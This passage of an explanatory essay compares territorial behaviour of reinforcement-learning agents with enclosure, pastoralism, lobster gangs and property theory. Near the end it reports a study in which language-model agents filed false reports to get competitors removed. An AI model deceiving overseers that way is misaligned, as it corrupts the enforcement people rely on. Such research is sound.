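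The comparison also differs from the one in the orchard. English commons had rules about use, which manorial courts could enforce, so enclosure replaced shared management rather than unrestricted use. The enclosure acts also brought new roads and consolidated scattered holdings. Heldring and colleagues warn that their results do not isolate the effect of moving from common to private ownership.

The evidence on inequality is more direct. Enclosure raised the Gini coefficient for the value of land by 0.22, against an average of 0.74. In a parish that started at the average, equality (one minus the Gini coefficient) would fall from 0.26 to 0.04, and very few people would own almost all the land. At Barton-upon-Humber, which the paper uses as an example, three families owned 63% of the parish after enclosure.

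Some of this came from the way enclosure happened. The owners of about three-quarters of the land by value could usually overrule everyone else. Owners then had to pay for surveys, roads and fences, at an average of at least £12 an acre. At that rate, a farmer with 20 acres would have owed £240, almost five years' income, and many who could not borrow probably had to sell. The number of small landowners fell by 21% in Northamptonshire parishes after enclosure and did not change in parishes that stayed open, according to earlier work cited in a Cato Institute research brief on the study (2023).

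The Gini coefficient also leaves out labourers who had only grazed a cow or cut fuel on the common, because it covers only people who owned or rented plots. Weitzman's result about uncompensated users concerns people like these labourers, and a measure of land ownership cannot show how much they lost.

In the earlier example from Baker and Conning's model, workers gained only if enclosure raised output by more than half. A rise of 45% would fall just short of that, and a rise of 10% far short. This is not an estimate of what happened, because the example's figures are illustrative and wheat yields are only part of what land produces. But it does show that the people who worked the land could lose even if farming improved a lot.

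### Open pasture in the Chad Basin

Every year, when the floods recede, herders from Cameroon, Niger and Nigeria bring more than 200,000 cattle to the Logone Floodplain in northern Cameroon. Nobody assigns pastures, and each herder decides alone where to camp. Moritz, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Ideal Free Distributions of Mobile Pastoralists in Multiple Seasonal Grazing Areas*, report no major conflicts among the herders and no sign of overuse, which suggests that exclusion is not necessary to conserve a shared resource.

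The "ideal free distribution" in the title is a model from biology that assumes foragers know how good each place is and can move wherever they like. Suppose 40 herds share two pastures, one with 300 units of grass and the other with 100. If 25 herds use the richer pasture and 15 the poorer, each herd gets 12 units in the richer pasture and fewer than 7 in the poorer, so herds in the poorer pasture have reason to move. They stop moving when 30 herds are in the richer pasture and 10 in the poorer, because every herd then gets 10 units.

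Moritz and colleagues tested whether herders spread out in this way by mapping every camp in the floodplain and around nearby Lake Maga at the end of three dry seasons, from 2010 to 2012. They compared the number of cattle in each camping area with satellite measurements of green vegetation, and found evidence of the predicted pattern in both places. Herders send scouts ahead and share what they learn, which helps them come close to having the good information that the model assumes.

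Matching herds to grass keeps any one pasture from becoming much more crowded than the rest, but it does not limit the total number of herds. If 80 herds arrived in the example instead of 40, they could spread out just as evenly, and each would get 5 units. An even spread is therefore evidence of efficient and fairly equal use, but it is not by itself evidence of sustainable use.

The pasture survives open access in large part because up to two-thirds of the plants' mass is underground, where cattle cannot eat it, and because rain and floods keep herds away for about six months of the year. Herders can hardly kill such a pasture the way agents can kill a patch of apples, so this case does not show that an easily destroyed resource would survive open access.

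A later influx of refugees came close to testing the effect of total grazing pressure. *Pastoralist refugee crisis tests the resilience of open property regime* (2019) reports that more than 1,000 herding households fleeing Boko Haram in Nigeria nearly doubled the grazing pressure on the floodplain. Herds still spread out to match the distribution of grass, and long-term livestock figures suggested that the system was coping.

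Haller and colleagues, however, argued in 2013 that open access was degrading the Logone floodplain through overgrazing. Moritz replied in *Misreading a pastoral property regime in the Logone floodplain, Cameroon* (2017) that ecological research contradicts this. The peace among herders did not extend to fishers in the area. In December 2021, a long-running conflict between the two groups left 66 people dead, 112 villages burned and 100,000 people displaced, according to an interview in Art of Range's *Pastoralists Displaced in Cameroon, Africa*.

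In *Emergent sustainability in open property regimes*, Moritz, Behnke and colleagues (2018) extended the argument to eight cases, including fisheries, shifting agriculture and desert foraging, and identified eight conditions that let open access last. Grabmeier's summary for Ohio State University, *People can sustainably share resources, under some conditions* (2018), mentions freedom of movement, few people, a low market price, resources that vary from place to place and a habit of sharing. Users usually ask permission from whoever is already there and almost always get it.

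Under several of these conditions, economists would expect nobody to exclude others, because a resource that sells for little is less worth guarding and one that moves with the rain is harder to guard. Moritz and colleagues add that changed conditions can turn open access into either group ownership or depletion. But they chose cases they already knew had lasted, so the eight examples show that open access can work, not how often it does.

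Exclusion could even do harm in such a place. Moritz told Grabmeier that the wrong way to use this land would be to fence it and keep cattle there all year, including the months when no grass grows. The trees in the orchard never move and have no dry season, so an agent does not suffer this harm by staying in its corner.

### Simulated results with and without a field counterpart

| Result in the simulations | Closest field case | Main difference |
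|---|---|---|
| One guard keeps a patch stocked while others strip the land around it | Owl limpets | The intruders are smaller species |
| Exclusion has more effect where land is easy to guard | Nesting and feeding birds | People can also guard sparse land by controlling who belongs |
| Two agents hold a room together | Lobster gangs in Maine | Gangs choose their members |
| Easier exclusion makes shares less equal | English enclosures | Law, and the cost of enclosing, did much of the work |
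| An orchard collapses, then recovers as agents learn to tag | None of these | Researchers arrived after the territories had formed |
| The group does best when only some agents can tag | None of these | Nobody has disarmed some of the rivals and compared |

The limpet is the closest match to the learning agents, and it supports the claim that guarding a place can protect what grows there. The animal studies don't support the recovery on the open map in the same way, because birds and limpets that lose a fight can feed somewhere else straight away, while agents in time-out can't.

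Cutting a lobsterman's traps is closer to a time-out. He catches less wherever he fishes until he replaces them, so the penalty both defends a boundary and reduces total fishing. Records of how many traps each gang destroyed, and how long the owners took to replace them, would help separate those two effects in Maine.

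## Whether a learned territory is property

A lobster gang in Maine and the armed agent in the corner of the orchard both keep their territory by penalizing intruders. Fishers on that coast also share an understanding of which harbour's boats fish where. The 2017 experiments provide no evidence that the eleven unarmed agents had any such understanding about the corner. How much this difference matters depends on whether property requires a shared understanding.

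### The case for the analogy and the case against

The armed agent learned to hold a territory by trial and error. Perolat and colleagues contrast this with most game-theory models, whose designers write strategies such as tit-for-tat by hand.

The agent also harvested as an owner would. Perolat and colleagues call an agent an "owner" if it alone has access to a resource, and they expect an owner to harvest sparingly because it alone will collect what grows later. By that definition, the armed agent owned its corner as long as it kept the others out. It had no legal title, but the gold miners in California also had none when they divided up their claims.

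One argument against calling a learned territory property is that the researchers gave the agent so much help. They gave only this agent a beam, and firing it takes only time, so the agent runs none of the risks that a bird or a lobsterman does in defending a territory. In other experiments, they also built the walls. The rivals' behaviour is ambiguous too. The unarmed agents may have stayed out only to avoid the beam, in which case they would enter the territory if the beam were removed.

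A holder's incentives are the same whether a beam, a wall or a court keeps rivals away, so the armed agent is a good model of an owner's incentives. But property also involves how other people treat the holder's claim, and the agent's careful harvesting is not evidence of that.

### Five rights and the duties behind them

In *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, Schlager and Ostrom (1992) split property in a shared resource into five rights. They define a right as the authority to do something and stress that every right implies a duty on someone else to observe it. The last two columns of the table apply their list to the armed agent.

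| Right | Meaning | Can the armed agent do it? | Has any rival shown that it accepts a duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | enter the area | yes | no |
| Withdrawal | take what grows there | yes | no |
| Management | set rules for use and make improvements | only by limiting its own picking | no |
| Exclusion | decide who may enter | it can keep agents out, but cannot tell one rival from another | no |
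| Alienation | sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion | no | no |

Schlager and Ostrom name four positions. Authorised users have access and withdrawal, claimants can also manage the resource, proprietors can also exclude others, and owners can also sell or lease those powers. The armed agent looks somewhat like a proprietor in what it can do. In terms of rights, though, all twelve agents are squatters, a fifth position that Schlager and Ostrom mention in a footnote for those who use a resource without any rights and at their own risk.

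Property rights don't always require a government. Schlager and Ostrom call rights "de facto" when users define and enforce them among themselves without official recognition. Having such a right takes more than controlling the resource, because the other users have to accept the arrangement. Schlager and Ostrom class Maine's lobster gangs as de facto proprietors, since the members decide who may fish and how but cannot sell that power.

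The gangs' rights still depended on force. After about 1920, motors let fishers from the inner bays of southern Maine reach open water that other harbours had kept to themselves. The open-water fishers cut the newcomers' traps at first, then decided that a permanent fight was not worth it, and the boundaries gradually gave way. On Monhegan Island, by contrast, fishers persuaded the state legislature to close their waters for about half the year. The state patrols during the closed months, and the islanders patrol during the open season. An agent in the orchard can only patrol its own territory, as the islanders do in the open season, and it has to do so alone.

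### Restraint that depends on other people's restraint

David Hume thought that property came from a convention. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he starts from the fact that possessions are scarce and easy to take. Each of us does better by leaving the other's goods alone, provided that the other does the same. Once we each know this about the other, we both hold back. Hume thought it made no sense to speak of property before such a convention existed.

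Hume's theory supports the analogy in one way, because it does not require anyone to negotiate. He compares the convention to two men who row a boat in time without having promised to. The rule "arises gradually, and acquires force by a slow progression" as people experience the trouble that comes from breaking it. Learning by trial and error could plausibly work like that.

Hume's convention has to be mutual, and the arrangement in the experiment with one armed agent is not. The unarmed agents hold no ground that the guard could leave alone, so they get nothing in return for staying out. The walled maps are a better test, because all twelve agents there have beams and several could hold regions. Two neighbours might each stay at home because invading the other's region would leave their own open. Perolat and colleagues don't report whether any agents did this.

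A convention also protects a holder only from those who follow it. Schlager and Ostrom describe fishers at Valença in Brazil who divided an estuary between different types of gear and drew lots for the best spots. The system worked for decades, while nobody else wanted to fish there. Then a government loan scheme helped wealthy locals buy nylon nets, and they hired crews who had never fished. The two groups fought, some fishers were shot, and the fishery was so badly overfished that people abandoned it. Similarly, agents in the Territory games that had trained with peaceful neighbours did badly among aggressive strangers.

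### Hawks, Doves and holders

Biologists have a simple model of how respect for possession could last without any authority. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) considers two animals that want the same thing. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove displays, but retreats if the other attacks. Let $v$ be the value of winning and $h$ the harm from an injury. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects $(v-h)/2$. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets $v$ and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves get $v/2$ each on average.

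A third strategy, Bourgeois, is to play Hawk when already in possession and Dove when arriving second. Suppose $v$ is 4, $h$ is 10 and each animal is the holder in half its contests. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy on the left.

| | Against Hawk | Against Dove | Against Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |

In a population of Bourgeois animals, each gets 2 on average. A lone Hawk among them gets only 0.5, because half of its opponents are holders and fight back. A lone Dove gets 1. No newcomer does better by behaving differently, so biologists call the population evolutionarily stable. Intruders retreat out of self-interest, without outside enforcement or an agreement.

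The general condition comes from comparing the two payoffs against Bourgeois:

$$\frac{v}{2} > \frac{3v-h}{4}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad h > v$$

An injury has to cost more than the prize is worth. If it costs less, the stable outcome is for everyone to fight.

Gintis (2007), in *The evolution of private property*, builds on this game to explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they have it. He models the effect as respect for private property in the absence of courts, and notes that many species recognise the claim of whoever already holds a territory. One of his examples is the speckled wood butterfly, whose territories near Oxford are shafts of sunlight, according to a summary by Econlib (2013). The 2017 agents have no obvious counterpart to the endowment effect. Their networks estimate the value of what an agent sees from the image alone, so a stocked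 patch is worth as much to an intruder as to the agent that looked after it.

### The opposite convention

The same arithmetic supports the opposite rule, under which intruders always fight and holders always give way, though nobody would call that property. Two animals that follow this rule also never fight each other and average 2. A lone Bourgeois animal among them fights whenever it is the holder and averages −0.5. Maynard Smith and Parker show that both conventions are stable when two rivals differ only in who came first. The model explains how possession could settle disputes, but not why the holder should win.

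They do give a reason to expect the familiar rule when one side has more to gain than the other. A holder may have explored its territory, built a nest and settled boundaries with its neighbours, so it loses more by leaving than an intruder does. In their analysis of contests won by the animal that persists longer, a population that starts out ignoring this difference can evolve to favour the side with more to gain, but not the other side.

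A convention that the holder keeps a patch and a convention that the holder gives way to newcomers would both prevent fights. When the resource is depletable, though, only the first gives agents a reason to leave apples on the trees. If holders always gave way, a patch would change hands whenever another agent arrived, and a holder could rarely count on collecting what grew back.

Learning agents can divide into Hawks and Doves without following either convention. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two deep Q-learning agents to cross a grid without colliding. Both faced the same task, but one learned to go straight across while the other learned to wait or step aside. The agent that happened to reach its target first in training became the one that went straight across. Its priority therefore depended on which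 agent it was, not on possession. An agent that always wins a patch in the orchard could have the same kind of advantage.

### A weapon that may be too mild

Respect for possession depends on fights being dangerous. Parker and Rubenstein argue in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that both conventions are stable only if an animal that fights can do enough damage. The beam in the commons game may be too mild to meet this condition.

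Suppose an intruder meets an equally armed agent at a patch that yields 0.10 apples a step. If they fight, each has an even chance of hitting first, and the winner has the patch to itself for the 25-step time-out, which is worth 2.5 apples. The loser gets nothing, so fighting is worth 1.25 apples on average. If the intruder instead retreats to ground that yields 0.04 apples a step, it collects 1 apple in the same time, so it should fight.

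With even odds, fighting is worthwhile whenever the patch yields more than twice as much as the ground elsewhere. A careful holder surrounded by stripped land is in the worst position, because its rivals lose almost nothing if they fight and fail. A longer time-out doesn't change this calculation when only two agents are involved, since it keeps the loser away for longer but also gives the winner more time with the patch. It would discourage fighting only if another challenger were likely to displace the winner before the loser returned.

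The calculation leaves out the time spent fighting and any advantage in position. An agent guarding a single entrance probably hits first in most fights, which could be enough to make intruders retreat. But they would then be yielding to a stronger opponent. The same is true of the one-beam experiment, where an intruder had no chance of winning. Maynard Smith and Parker distinguish differences in fighting ability from differences, such as who arrived first, that can settle a contest by convention alone.

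The version of Harvest with fines might be a better place to look for a convention, because a hit there lowers the target's reward by 50, far more than a small patch of apples is worth.

### Tests of respect for a claim

Researchers could distinguish fear of a weapon from respect for possession, and respect for possession from property. The table lists the expected result in each case.

| Test | Rivals avoid a weapon | Rivals respect possession | Rivals recognise property |
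|---|---|---|---|
| Change which of two equally strong agents arrives first | the same agent, or the better position, still wins | the first to arrive wins | the agent with the claim wins |
| Switch off the holder's beam | rivals move in | rivals move in once they learn that the holder cannot fight | rivals stay out, at least if others enforce the claim |
| Take the holder away, then bring it back | the stronger agent gets the patch | the newcomer keeps the patch | the newcomer gives the patch back |
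| Send an intruder into a neighbour's patch | bystanders fire only if they gain from it | bystanders fire only if they gain from it | bystanders fire even at some cost |
| Let the holder hand its patch to a weaker agent | rivals move in | rivals stay out while the new holder is there | rivals stay out even before the new holder arrives |

To test whether rivals would stay out of an established territory after its holder lost the tagging beam, researchers would have to train agents with the beam and then switch it off. Perolat and colleagues ran a similar experiment, training agents on the open map with tagging disabled, but it cannot show whether rivals would stay out because those agents never had a beam to avoid.

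Habit could make the result misleading. If the rivals' policies no longer change, they may keep avoiding the corner because they cannot see that the beam is off. Similarly, DeepMind's bots for the Partnership map kept to their own side of the room after the penalty for crossing the line ended. The rivals should therefore keep learning and making some random moves. If they still avoided the corner after entering it unharmed many times, a claim would explain this better than fear.

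The 2017 agents would need distinct colours and a memory to pass the test of leaving and returning. Some fishers recognise a claim even when its holder is absent. Schlager and Ostrom describe crews at Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who each choose a place for their net at the start of the season. If a crew moves elsewhere, nobody else may use the place without that crew's permission. An animal playing the Bourgeois strategy would take the empty place and defend it against the returning crew.

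A bystander may fire at an intruder in a neighbour's patch simply because it gains by removing a competitor. Researchers could compare how often it fires at the intruder there with how often it fires at the same agent, at the same distance, on unclaimed ground. The difference would be how much of the firing depends on the neighbour's claim.

A guarded corner differs even more from property that its holder can transfer. Hume argues in *Of the transference of property by consent* that fixed possession alone would leave many things with people who have little use for them, so owners must be able to pass them on. Because a change of owner is invisible, people mark it with symbols, such as handing over the keys of a granary in place of the corn. At Ascension Bay in Mexico, lobster fishers sell and barter sections of the sea bed to other members of their cooperative, and everyone knows about the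 sales. In the orchard, a holder could give up its patch by leaving, but it cannot make the others treat a particular successor as the new holder.

Perolat and colleagues ran none of these five tests. The closest results come from simulations about food and rules, in which researchers either interfered with trained agents or studied how agents learn to punish.

### Food left beside a campfire

In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Garbus and Pollack (2023) gave four learning agents no beam. By day the agents gather fruit or greens from the corners of a grid. They earn ten times as much per step from eating both foods together as from eating one. At night a heavy penalty for standing in the dark keeps them around a campfire. They can put food down and pick it up, but the game has no action for trading or stealing.

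After about 55,000 rounds of training, the agents in four of five runs had formed pairs that traded. Each agent put food on the ground, and the two then swapped places to collect each other's food. Garbus and Pollack took control of one agent at a time and tried to cheat its partner. Every partner took its food back in time, because the agents had learned to stand far enough apart to do so.

The agents had learned to protect an offer against a partner, but often not against outsiders. When Garbus and Pollack steered an agent from one pair towards another, it took food from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs ignored the thief, while others refused to trade when an outsider stood next to them or stopped trading after a theft. Because the researchers steered the thief, the test shows how well the pairs could defend their food, but not whether other agents would have left it alone.

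In the fifth run, one agent regularly dropped some of its greens for a second, which went to collect them, leaving the first free to trade with a third. Garbus and Pollack compare this to tolerated theft, in which an animal gives up food that isn't worth defending. When they stopped the first agent from leaving the greens, the second got in the way of the trade. Similar behaviour appeared in three of ten further runs with unequal supplies of the two foods.

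Withholding the greens was much like switching off a holder's beam, since each removes a possible reason for a rival to stay away. The rival's restraint ended at once, so it had been staying away to get the greens. But it could see that there were no greens to collect, whereas a rival in the orchard cannot see that a beam is off.

The game gave agents no way to take food that another agent was carrying, so the rules secured that part of the agents' possession, much as the walls do on some maps of the orchard. The trades show that learners can exchange control of one good for control of another, but the agents never had to respect a claim to a place.

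### Learning to enforce a rule

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020) showed that agents in a foraging game with poisonous berries can learn to punish others for breaking a rule. The poison takes effect later, so agents struggle to connect their illness with what they ate. Under a taboo, other agents punish anyone who eats the berries. This gives agents an immediate reason to avoid the berries, and they did better with the taboo.

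Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, also helped agents learn to punish violations and obey the taboos faster and more reliably, and results improved in the middle stages of training. This "silly rule" may have helped by giving agents more chances to practise. A larger team published the work in a journal in 2022.

This is good evidence that trial and error can produce enforcement by others, which the orchard lacks. But the researchers chose the taboos, and both were about what an agent ate. A version about property would make it taboo to pick apples in a patch that another agent holds. Agents would have to keep track of who held what, which is harder than recognising a forbidden berry. If they learned to enforce this taboo, it would show that learners can maintain property once someone has supplied the rule, but not whether they could invent the rule themselves.

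Enforcement by others is also easy to misuse. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let language-model agents report rule-breakers for removal. In some settings, badly behaved agents filed false reports to get rid of competitors.

Agents can also follow rules without punishment. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024), agents infer rules from how experienced agents behave, and then comply. The rules persist as agents join and leave the population, and agents can converge on shared rules even when they start with none. Agents like these might well stay out of a patch after its holder lost its beam. But the study is about how agents learn the rules and leaves open why they would want to obey them, and the self-interested agents in the orchard would need a reason to.

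### Exclusion by vote

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse* (Rehm, 2026) studies exclusion through laws that agents vote on. Five language-model agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. After each harvest, they can propose laws, written as short computer programs. The software tests each proposal and shows voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approves the law, the software applies it in every later round. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents or permanently remove an agent.

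In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, the five agents together have the powers of proprietors, because they can regulate the harvest and decide who takes part. The losing side cannot ignore a law, and no agent has to stand guard. This arrangement is closer to property than anything in the orchard, but the powers belong to the group, and no individual agent owns part of the lake.

In the harshest version of the fishery, the lake cannot feed all five agents. Each needs 7 fish a round, or 35 in total, but the lake eventually yields at most 28. Removing one agent early enough would reduce demand to 28. An orchard with too many pickers has the same problem, and agents there tag one another without consulting anyone.

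Rehm's agents often proposed removal but almost always rejected it. Across all three levels of scarcity, 16.9% of the 2,171 proposals were bills whose preview named a victim, and 1.6% of those bills passed (about 6 of 367). Limits on catches made up 46.6% of proposals, and 35.4% of those limits passed. In the harshest version, only 2.5% of groups reached the end without any member starving.

When the group began with a treasury of 100 units, agents hardly ever proposed removing anyone. They voted to share out the money, and in the harshest version 27.5% of groups finished without starvation. Nearly all of those groups still had all five members. Agents in the orchard cannot share this way because they cannot store apples or give them to one another.

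Voters were also much readier to accept a rule that might exclude somebody later than to exclude a particular member now. Rehm showed voters different previews of the same removal law. The law got 8.3% of votes when the preview named someone to remove immediately and 54.7% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Most voters in the second case described the removal in their own words, so they had not missed it.

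Voters gave more weight to procedure than to harm. Approval for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when voters read a note saying that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning. The bill met none of these conditions. Approval fell by only 10 points when the note said that the removed agent would not survive. Voters treated membership somewhat like a right that the group could take away only for cause. They had probably absorbed this idea from the human writing they were trained on, much as people bring an idea of theft into the laboratory. The agents in the orchard started without such ideas, so any respect for a claim among them would have to come from the game itself.
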